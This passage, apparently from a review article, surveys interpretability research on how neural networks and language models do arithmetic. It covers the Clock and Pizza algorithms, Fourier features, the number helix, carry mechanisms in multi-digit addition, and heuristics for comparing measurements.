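The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this sum slightly reduced the network's loss (its measure of error). Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, whereas removing all the others improved it a little. Nanda and colleagues also found the intermediate results that an algorithm label should imply, in the form of directions in the MLP's activity that match cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), with 93% to 98% of the variation explained.

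### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and described an alternative. The Clock requires multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this multiplication, so they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they held constant, training both on addition modulo 59.

The network with constant attention also puts numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example with modulus 12, 10 is the point (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is the point (0, 1). Their average, (0.25, 0.07), lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. 4 and 9 also add up to 1, and their average lies directly opposite, at 195°. The averages of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line the average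 is on. The method is called "Pizza" because these lines cut the disc into slices.

The method has a weak spot. The average of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The closer two numbers are to being opposite each other, the weaker the signal. The formula for the Pizza's scores therefore has an extra factor:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

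Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Two networks can thus give the same answers and still differ measurably. Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b, on a scale where 0 means that the difference accounts for all the variation and 1 means that it accounts for none. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. They also compared the effects of slightly changing the first number's vector and the second's. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so the effects should match. Their similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

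A single Pizza adds poorly. When the researchers kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. Each circle has a different frequency and so fails on different pairs, which allows the circles to compensate for one another's errors, an effect Zhong and colleagues call "ensembling". The algorithm they named is therefore a collection of unreliable parts whose contributions add up, much like the heuristics in Llama 3.

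### The approximate Chinese remainder account

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. Their paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders, as in the 226 − 68 example. With modulus 91 (7 × 13), the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

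This shouldn't work for 113 or 59, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that only roughly share a remainder. With modulus 66, a neuron of frequency 11 follows a wave that repeats every 6 numbers, so it responds equally to all multiples of 6. With modulus 67, the same frequency repeats every 6.09 numbers. The neuron responds most to the approximate coset 0, 6, 12, 18, 49, 55 and 61, and its response weakens slightly with each step of 6 away from 0 in either direction (one step back from 0 wraps round to 61). Neurons of several frequencies each pick out an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the answer gets the highest total because it is in all of them.

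They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with modulus 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than 0.6. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds about two frequencies. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in networks with and without attention. In networks made only of MLPs, replacing neurons with fitted waves could preserve 100% accuracy at every depth they tried.

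The account covers so much partly because it doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is the only point on which the Clock and the Pizza differ. It also gives no reason to expect trouble with opposite numbers in particular, whereas the Pizza label correctly predicts that trouble.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two networks that Zhong's group had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and plotted the inputs to each group for all pairs of numbers. If a network has already added the angles, the points should lie on a circle. If it has averaged the two numbers, they should fill a disc. Both networks produced a disc, including the one labelled a Clock. After statistically comparing hundreds of trained networks, the researchers concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

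The differences that Zhong's group measured in gradients and logits could still be real, since two networks can share a first step and diverge later. But the claim in the name, that the network adds angles before the MLP, now looks doubtful for the type of network that inspired it. The final formula for the scores fitted that type of network well, and people took the fit as evidence for a particular way of computing them.

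### Waves in pretrained language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 108 and 58 fall at the same point, so the circle gives only their last digit. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model deals with this. They trained GPT-2-XL further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen questions right.

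They converted the output of each layer into logits and broke these down into waves with a Fourier transform, a standard method for expressing any pattern as a sum of waves. Long waves favoured numbers of roughly the right size. Short ones, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured numbers with the right parity or last digit. The researchers then filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods of roughly 10 or less):

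| Filtered from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit this division of labour. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

The waves seem to come from general training on text. GPT-2-small reached only 54% accuracy when it learned addition from scratch, but 100% when it started with the number vectors of a pretrained model. Other models have similar vectors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that wave-based probes can decode numbers in ordinary sentences from the activations of six models in three families.

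Nikankin and colleagues object that GPT-2-XL was trained specifically on addition, and they call Fourier features "only a partial view" because many other features and heuristics contribute. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence from models without such training. GPT-J and Phi-2 showed similar waves in their logits when given four worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's wrong answers were always off by a multiple of ten. The pattern in the wrong answers is weak evidence for waves, because any method that works out the last digit separately would produce the same errors.

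### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models with no extra training add numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that a model represents a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 360° × a/T for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 37, the period-10 pair gives a point seven-tenths of the way round a circle, the period-2 pair marks the number as odd, and the period-100 pair and 37 itself give its size. With just one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, so they call the full shape a generalised helix.

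To test this, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a vector at that number's position. The true vector from the correct sum raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions along which the vectors vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The helix description of the representation also held for numbers left out of the fit.

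At the "=" sign, a helix for a + b accounted for much of the activity that matters for the answer. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring in the helices for a and b, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of their performance.

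The Clock label implies that the network uses trigonometric identities to compute the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that "we do not know the exact mechanism", yet they regard the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the Clock. But that helix is only a representation of the answer, and a model that averaged points, used thousands of heuristics or looked up the sum in a table could represent it the same way. Their experiments therefore support the claim that the model represents numbers as waves much better than the claim that it adds by the Clock.

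They are also less confident about Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b fits less well. They suspect that its more complicated MLPs allow other methods, and point out that some neurons Nikankin's group found in Llama 3 look unlike anything in GPT-J. They say the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble".

The two studies overlap less than their lists of models suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers only up to 99 and added a short instruction to the prompt. GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right and Pythia 77.2%, far more than in the bag-of-heuristics study. They propose the Clock only for addition. On multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so the models' representations of numbers must have some further structure that matters for those tasks, which fits the "partial view" objection.

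However, failing to find tidy waves doesn't show that there is no algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies modular multiplication, which earlier researchers had thought messier than addition because it seemed to involve waves of every frequency. The mess came from how they had ordered the numbers. With modulus 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the sixth, which is 1 (2 × 4 is 8, which leaves remainder 1). With the numbers in this order, multiplication becomes addition of their positions, and a network trained with modulus 113 showed only a few clean frequencies. A researcher who kept to the usual order might well have called the same neurons a bag of heuristics.

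### "Ends in 8" or a wave of period 10

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the literature into "algorithmic evidence" and "heuristic evidence", with the Clock on one side and the bag of heuristics on the other. As recently as July 2026, Naganna and colleagues still contrasted heuristic neurons with "a single coherent algorithm". For last digits, though, the mathematics makes the contrast hard to maintain. Compare a neuron that detects answers ending in 8 with one that follows a wave of period 10 peaking at 8:

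| Last digit | 8 | 7 or 9 | 6 or 0 | 5 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

The detector is exactly the sum of a constant and five waves that peak at 8, with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Four of these periods are the short ones that Zhou's group found in GPT-2-XL. The wave is also a sum of ten detectors, one per digit, weighted by the numbers in the table. A complete set of waves can therefore express exactly what a complete set of detectors can.

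A single neuron can fit both the trigonometric and the heuristic description. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a function that suppresses low values. If the sum is a wave of period 10 that peaks at 8, and the function cuts off everything below 90% of the peak, the neuron fires only for numbers ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the sums, while Nikankin's group labelled neurons by the function's output.

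The labelling methods also do not distinguish a pure wave from a last-digit rule. The matching program from the bag-of-heuristics study uses only the prompts on which a neuron scores highest. A pure wave that peaks at 8 is highest on exactly the answers that end in 8, so it would match the rule for that digit perfectly. It would also get a perfect score on the measure that Arora and colleagues used to find a neuron for each last digit.

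The wave account does have the advantage of predicting a pattern that Arora's group found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If a model builds its sums from waves that suit base 10, it should have neurons for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 but not by 3, 7 or 9. "Bag of heuristics" is compatible with that result but doesn't predict it. But a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 doesn't account for the neuron for multiples of 13 that Nikankin's group found in multiplication.

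Deleting a neuron would better distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose an answer ends in 6. If the neurons are independent detectors, removing the one for 8 should make no difference. If they jointly form a wave, each contributes an arrow on a circle, and the arrows sum to one that points at 6. Removing an arrow that points towards 8 turns the sum away from 8, so any new mistakes should tend towards 5. The published knockouts compare sums that a heuristic covers with sums that it doesn't, which hides this effect by mixing nearby digits with distant ones.

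### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to comparing the two descriptions on the same neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months as a circle, but it doesn't use the circle to add. It adds 6 and 8 first and converts the total into a month in later layers. They used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs, around layer 18, and copied the result into an ordinary addition prompt. The model answered 14. Under the obvious label, "moves six places round the circle of months", the copied result should have stood for February, the second month. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100.

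Copying the result for August made both 14 and 114 more likely. Waves with periods of 100 or less can't distinguish these numbers, but neither can detectors for the last two digits. The size neurons that Nikankin's group described, such as one for answers between 150 and 180, would have distinguished them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in questions about months because the sums are always small.

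They traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping only these 28 and removing the rest of the MLP's neurons in that layer left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron contributes a vector in a shared plane, and the total of these vectors points to the answer's position on a circle of that period.

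Individually, several of these neurons look just like heuristics. One responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and another when both numbers are even. Removing these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. This doesn't show whether the neurons are heuristics or waves, because a parity detector and a wave of period 2 are the same up to a constant. Another neuron, in questions about time, multiplies two signals, one active when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the other when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. This is a narrow rule, but it also multiplies a function of a by a function of b, which the Clock requires and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. About 17 of the 28 neurons split their inputs in this way for months, weekdays and hours, but none did so for plain addition.

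Describing the neurons by their groups makes a prediction that a list of separate rules doesn't. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the waves on addition alone, then used them to set the waves to a different total in questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers changed to match. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal strength, which suggests that other signals also contribute to the answer.

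In layer 18, then, "heuristic" fairly describes many single neurons, but "wave" better describes the groups they form. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* treats such labels as competing high-level summaries of the model's behaviour, and acknowledges that finding the most accurate summary doesn't identify the algorithm the model uses. The study of the 28 neurons covers only addition in one layer of one model, while Nikankin's group labelled 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. Nobody has yet shown how many of those 3,200 also form groups by period.

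## Carrying in multi-digit arithmetic

A neuron for "ends in 8" and a wave of period 10 both describe a single column of a sum. Neither shows how one column affects the next, which column addition handles by carrying. To add 17 and 25 by the school method, you add 7 and 5 to get 12, write the 2, and carry the 1. You then add the carried 1 to the tens digits 1 and 2 to get 4, so the answer is 42.

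The claim that a model performs column addition is easy to test by changing the carry. When two numbers are added, the carry is always 0 or 1, and the effect of changing it is easy to calculate. In 17 + 25, changing the carry from 1 to 0 and keeping everything else the same would give 32 instead of 42. The swaps between digit groups in Llama 3 excluded carries, so they could not test whether the model behaves this way.

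### The carry and the tens digit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran this test as part of a benchmark for interpretability methods. Call the tens digits of the two numbers A and B, and the units digits a and b. Their proposed causal model is then:

carry = 1 if a + b is more than 9, otherwise 0

units digit of the answer = last digit of a + b

rest of the answer = A + B + carry

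Researchers looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, testing each model only on sums it got right. One of their methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), learned a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream to swap between two sums.

In half of the prompt pairs, one sum had a carry and the other didn't, but the calculations were otherwise as similar as possible. In one pair, the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. The source has no carry, so copying its carry value into the base should change the answer from 92 to 82. On pairs like this, swaps in Llama's middle layers seemed to locate a carry at the last token of the prompt.

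But 82 is also the answer to the source sum, so a part of the network that held only the tens digit of the answer would pass the test equally well. Mueller and colleagues warn that the apparent carry variable is "likely a representation of the tens-digit output", because the tens digit and the carry always changed together in these pairs. When they used random pairs instead, it failed completely.

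The table below gives the expected answer after a swap, depending on what the swapped part holds. The examples in the first and third rows come from the benchmark, and the others are invented.

| Base | Source | Carry | Sum of units digits | Tens digit of answer | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 23 + 41 = 64 | 28 + 46 = 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
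| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 37 | 72 | 77 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 21 + 23 = 44 | 32 | 34 | 42 | 44 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 38 + 46 = 84 | 42 | 44 | 82 | 84 |

The pairs in the top two rows can't separate any of the four possibilities, no matter how many a researcher collects. Each of the other pairs separates the carry from the tens digit. The last pair is also useful because both sums have a carry of 1, so swapping a real carry should leave the answer unchanged.

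The published scores average over the matched and the random pairs. In Llama, DAS reached 65% at its best layer and averaged 54% over layers. A part of the model that held only the tens digit would be right on every matched pair and, by luck, on roughly one random pair in ten, scoring about 55%. A swap that did nothing would be right only on the roughly half of random pairs where the carry happens to be the same, scoring about 25%. So 65% is at most weak evidence of a carry. In Gemma, no method scored above 44%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance.

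The low scores could mean that these models have no carry variable, or that they store it in a form that a linear method like DAS can't isolate, so the scores don't refute column addition. A study with only the matched pairs would have missed these low scores and reported a carry variable in Llama.

Probes do not help answer the question. *Addition in Four Movements* reports that linear probes could detect carries in Llama 3 8B Instruct almost perfectly by layer 19. By the same layer, other probes could identify the sum, and anyone who knows the two numbers and their sum can work out every carry.

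### Looking one digit ahead

Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B have one token per digit, so they write an answer one digit at a time from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the 4 in "147 + 255 = 402", the model must account for a carry that starts in the units column, two digits before it writes the units digit.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models handle this with a heuristic that looks at only one further column. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and c the carry into that column, which the heuristic doesn't know. The carry out of that column is

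⌊(t + c) / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With two numbers, c is either 0 or 1. If both values give the same result, the heuristic uses it. If they don't, it picks one of the two results at random.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. A carry from the units would only raise this to 14, so 1 goes to the hundreds column either way and the first digit of the answer is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the first digit is 3 unless a carry from the units raises the total to 10, which makes it 4. The units do produce a carry (7 + 5 = 12), so the correct first digit is 4, but the heuristic can't determine this because it doesn't use the units digits.

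This gives the heuristic a clear prediction about where errors should occur. Baeumel and colleagues tested it with 100 sums of each of five kinds, and scored the first digit of the answer:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from units stops at tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
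| Carry from tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors occur where the heuristic predicts, which is good evidence that these models have trouble using digits beyond the next column. But the last two rows also count against the heuristic as stated. A model that ignored the units digits could not tell these two kinds of sum apart, so its scores on them would add up to about 100%. If it guessed "carry" 70% of the time, for example, it would score 70% on one kind and 30% on the other. The actual totals are 148% for Mistral, 143% for the smaller Gemma and 174% for the larger one, so all three models must make some use of the units digits, though not reliably.

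The overall accuracy for adding two three-digit numbers supports the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and they treat this as an upper bound. With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B scored 92.2%, Mistral scored 94.0%, and Gemma 2 9B exceeded the bound with 98.8%. The bound is also too high, because it treats the 19 possible sums of two digits (0 to 18) as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, which occurs for one pair of random digits in ten, so the heuristic should be right only about 95% of the time.

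With more numbers to add, carries can be larger and more column sums become ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28. The units can contribute anything from 0 to 3, so the hundreds column receives either 2 or 3. These are the predictions for the first digit:

| Numbers to add | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 97.4% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 54.0% |

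Baeumel and colleagues report that Mistral and the Gemma models followed this decline closely but did worse than predicted with about eight or more numbers. They take the match as further evidence for the heuristic.

However, much of the predicted decline comes from the random choice, not from the short lookahead. Suppose four numbers have tens digits that sum to 27. The units would have to carry 3 to change the carry into the hundreds, which happens only 2% of the time with random digits. Choosing at random between the two possible carries would be wrong half the time, while always choosing the smaller one would be right 98% of the time. A system that looked one digit ahead and always picked the likelier carry would get the first digit right about 95% of the time with four numbers, and about 90% of the time even with eleven. Models that do as badly as the published curve must have another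 difficulty, such as adding up the columns.

Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it made almost no errors on the five kinds of sum. To make it work from left to right, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, whose sums it has to write as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token (223) depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds column, where the digits sum to 9. Accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply for sums like this. In Llama 3 70B, it was 79% without carries, 67% with a carry from the hundreds column, and 48% when the carry came from further right. The short lookahead therefore also occurs in larger models and in models that write several digits per token.

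### Do the digit groups pass on a carry?

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons for each digit group by Fisher score. A neuron has a high score if its activation is similar for all sums with the same two digits in a column (7 + 1 in the units, for instance) and different for other sums. In column addition, the units group would also have to pass any carry to the tens group.

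Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units group passes on a carry in Llama 3 8B, using the base sum 347 + 231 = 578 and the source sum 347 + 415 = 762, whose units digits sum to 12. If it does, copying the group's activity from the source into the base should give 582. If the group controls only its own digit, the result should be 572. The swap raised the probability of 572 far more than that of 582. The tens group behaved the same way. With its activity copied from 347 + 482 = 829, the model moved towards 528 and not 628. The researchers conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

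Each group may instead hold a finished digit of the answer, with any carry already included. A swap would then replace that digit and leave the neighbouring digits unchanged, as it did here. If so, the term "digit-position circuit" describes where Llama stores the answer but not how it computes it.

Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest sign of a carry. When it writes the hundreds digit, its hundreds group includes most of the neurons in each late layer, its tens group is large only in layers 28 to 31, and it has no units group. This pattern would be expected if the model uses the digits one column ahead. In the lookahead study, Baeumel and colleagues copied the tens group's activity from 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry, into 347 + 231, where it does not. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by 48.8.

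This experiment avoids the confusion in the benchmark. The source answer, 829, starts with 8, so a copied answer digit would have produced 8 instead of 6. Something in the tens group makes the rest of the network add one. It may be a finished carry or just the sum of the tens digits (12 instead of 7), which later layers turn into a carry. A source such as 347 + 255 = 602 could distinguish the two, because its tens digits sum to 9 and it carries to the hundreds only because of the carry from its units. A finished carry would change the base's first digit to 6, whereas the tens sum alone would leave it at 5.

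### The carry as a continuous quantity

The lookahead heuristic treats a carry as a whole number that the model either knows or guesses. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, argue that the model estimates it on a continuous scale. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add, and studied the activations in its last layer as it wrote each digit. For any column, they define the carry potential as

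Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

where t₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, t₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise and that the model in effect rounds it down. Errors should then be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two, as at 0.5 or 1.5. The off-by-one errors in Qwen followed this pattern. The best fit had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in error rates.

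The same idea also accounts for the lookahead heuristic's hard cases. Φ is 1.40 for the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, but 1.02 for 147 + 255 and 0.98 for 256 + 142. Whenever the tens digits sum to 9, Φ lies between 0.90 and 1.08, so a little noise can push the estimate across the threshold of 1. But the two accounts differ on which of these sums are hardest. The heuristic has a 50% chance of error on all of them, while a model estimating Φ with noise of 0.05 would get 240 + 150 (Φ = 0.90) wrong only 2% of the time and 245 + 154 (Φ = 0.99) wrong 42% of the time.

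At that noise level, the expected accuracy on random three-digit sums whose tens digits sum to 9 is about 68% with a carry from the units and 76% without one. Mistral and the two Gemma models scored 68% to 94% with a carry and 71% to 80% without. The noise level comes from a different model and a harder task, so the match may be partly luck, but these estimates are much closer to the scores than 50% is.

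If this account is right, "heuristic" is a questionable name for what the models do. Computing Φ exactly and rounding it down gives the right carry for every sum, so the procedure is an algorithm. It differs from column addition because no carry passes from one column to the next. The models' errors would come from executing the procedure imprecisely, and adding more rules would not fix them.

Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry directly. In columns whose own digits sum to 3, they found the direction from activations with a carry of 1 to those with a carry of 2. Pushing an activation along this direction changed the model's output from 4 to 5, and a smaller push was enough if the activation was near the border. They regard this as causal evidence for a continuous carry. But when the column sum is fixed at 3, a carry of 1 always gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 always gives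 5, so the carry and the answer digit change together, as in the benchmark's matched pairs. In the last layer, a push towards activations that produce 5 would almost certainly make 5 more likely. A better test would apply the same push in a column that sums to 6, where it should change 7 to 8 if the direction encodes the carry, but favour 5 if it encodes the answer digit.

Wen and colleagues tried to repair the model's errors by using one probe to read the column sum and another to read Φ, then overwriting the model's digit when it was inconsistent with the two readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. The share reached 96.0% when they supplied the true carry and kept the probe for the column sum, but only 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and kept the probe for Φ. Qwen therefore seems to represent each column's sum well and the carry from the right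 less well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that produces either.

### Shortcuts in multiplication

Carries are larger in multiplication than in addition, and they cause the most trouble in the middle of the answer. In 47 × 86 = 4,042, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6 = 42. The tens digit depends on 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, where the added 4 is carried from 42. A shortcut that uses only a few input digits can produce the final 2, but not the 4 before it. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues use this to explain why models learn the middle digits last.

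The order of learning is weak evidence on its own, because a model gradually learning the school method might also master the long carries last. Two papers that cite the result classify it differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* lists it among studies that found "structured and algorithmic approaches", while *Modular Arithmetic*, which shares three authors with that paper, cites it as evidence for "symbolic pattern recognition, not true numerical computation".

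### Carries that the model writes down

In all of these experiments, the model had to answer immediately, without writing out its working. A model that does write it out can record the carry ("7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1"), and its attention heads can retrieve it when the model reaches the next column. Because this working comes before the answer, it could be part of the calculation, unlike an explanation produced afterward, such as Claude's claim to have carried the one.

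*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this by comparing three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The first version was trained on example answers. The second was also trained on preferences between answers, and the third also went through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a program's checks of its answers.

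Writing out the working helped the final version most. On the sums it finished both ways, its accuracy rose from 86.9% without working to 93.1% with it. The earliest version went from 79.1% to 84.1% and the middle one from 83.3% to 80.8%, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison leaves out about a quarter of the final version's sums, mostly long ones, because that version sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer.

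Dalton also searched for an internal carry while the model worked. It used pairs of sums chosen so that flipping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. DAS produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs for the earliest version and 12.5% for the final one. Copying the activations for eight tokens at a time never produced it. Probes detected carries at the end of the prompt, but with only 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. As with Llama in the benchmark, these failures could mean there is no internal carry or that the methods failed to detect it.

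Dalton then took 51 correct solutions by the final version, prevented the model from attending to one piece of the working, and let it continue from there. Hiding the step that used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the digit in that column about as often as hiding a random step, which at first sight suggests that the model does not use the written carry.

But the step before it usually mentions the carry too ("12, so write 2 and carry 1"), and the model can recover the carry from there. When Dalton hid both steps, the final version got the digit wrong significantly more often than when a random pair of steps was hidden. For the earliest version, the difference was within the margin of error. So the final version seems to rely on the written carry, and it can use either step to get it. But the evidence isn't specific to the carry, because the hidden text also included the column's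 digits, and hiding both steps also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing.

Two further results show how strongly the text as a whole can steer the answer. Dalton collected ten sums that the earliest and final versions both got right without working, but that the earliest version had got wrong when it wrote out its working. When given this working, cut off just before the answer, the earliest version repeated the mistake all ten times and the final version seven times. On 100 sums, both versions got 98% or 99% right when they answered at once. When Dalton supplied two-thirds of a written solution and then asked for the answer immediately, accuracy dropped to 17–22%. With the complete working, it recovered to 89–96%.

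A model that can add two numbers in one step therefore doesn't simply fall back on that ability once it starts writing out its working. But complete working usually contains most of the answer's digits, which a model could copy without using any carry. Changing a single written carry would be a more direct test. In the working for 147 + 255, one could replace "carry 1" with "carry 0" after the units column and let the model continue. The model should answer 392 if it uses the written carry and 402 if it works out the carry again.

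## Comparing measurements and drawing logical conclusions

The textbook way to decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer is to convert both lengths to the same unit and compare the numbers. Since 110 cm is 1.1 m, 1.2 m is longer. A model could often answer such questions without converting units, because the length with the larger unit is more often than not the longer one, and so is the length with the larger number. Logic problems have similar cues. For example, a conclusion is more likely to follow when a problem contains many rules. As with the carry and the tens digit, researchers can tell whether a model uses a cue or the textbook method only from inputs on which the two give different answers.

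### Convert, then compare

Mutsumi Sasaki and colleagues tested the label "converts, then compares" in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two lengths or weights was larger, and the models had to answer at once. To measure how close a comparison is, they used a log margin:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

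Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04. The minus sign means the second length is larger. The margin is close to zero because 1.2 m is only 9% longer than 110 cm.

There are two natural ways to group the four terms:

(log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂) = 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04

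(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first grouping is the textbook method, since each bracket is a length in metres. The second compares the numbers with each other and the units with each other, then adds the results. Both give the right answer if the network computes them exactly. The second becomes a heuristic ensemble if the network keeps only rough versions of the two differences, such as "the first number is larger" and "the first unit is smaller". For 110 cm and 1.2 m, these two cues point to different answers, and the network follows the cue with more weight, whether or not it is right.

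All the models made more mistakes on close comparisons. In one set of tests, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75% to 79% when they differed by less than a factor of 1.6. A model that converted units a little imprecisely would also make its mistakes on close pairs, so this pattern doesn't count against the textbook label. Sasaki and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number difference and the unit difference, and found that errors cluster where the two cancel out. These are the same close pairs, because the margin is the sum of the two differences.

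### Predicting the model's preferences

Their next experiment separates the accounts better. They measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, then fitted simple linear formulas to predict this preference from different kinds of information. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, as the share of the variation in its preferences that each formula explained on held-out pairs:

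| Information in the formula | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths, converted to one unit | 69% | 4% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

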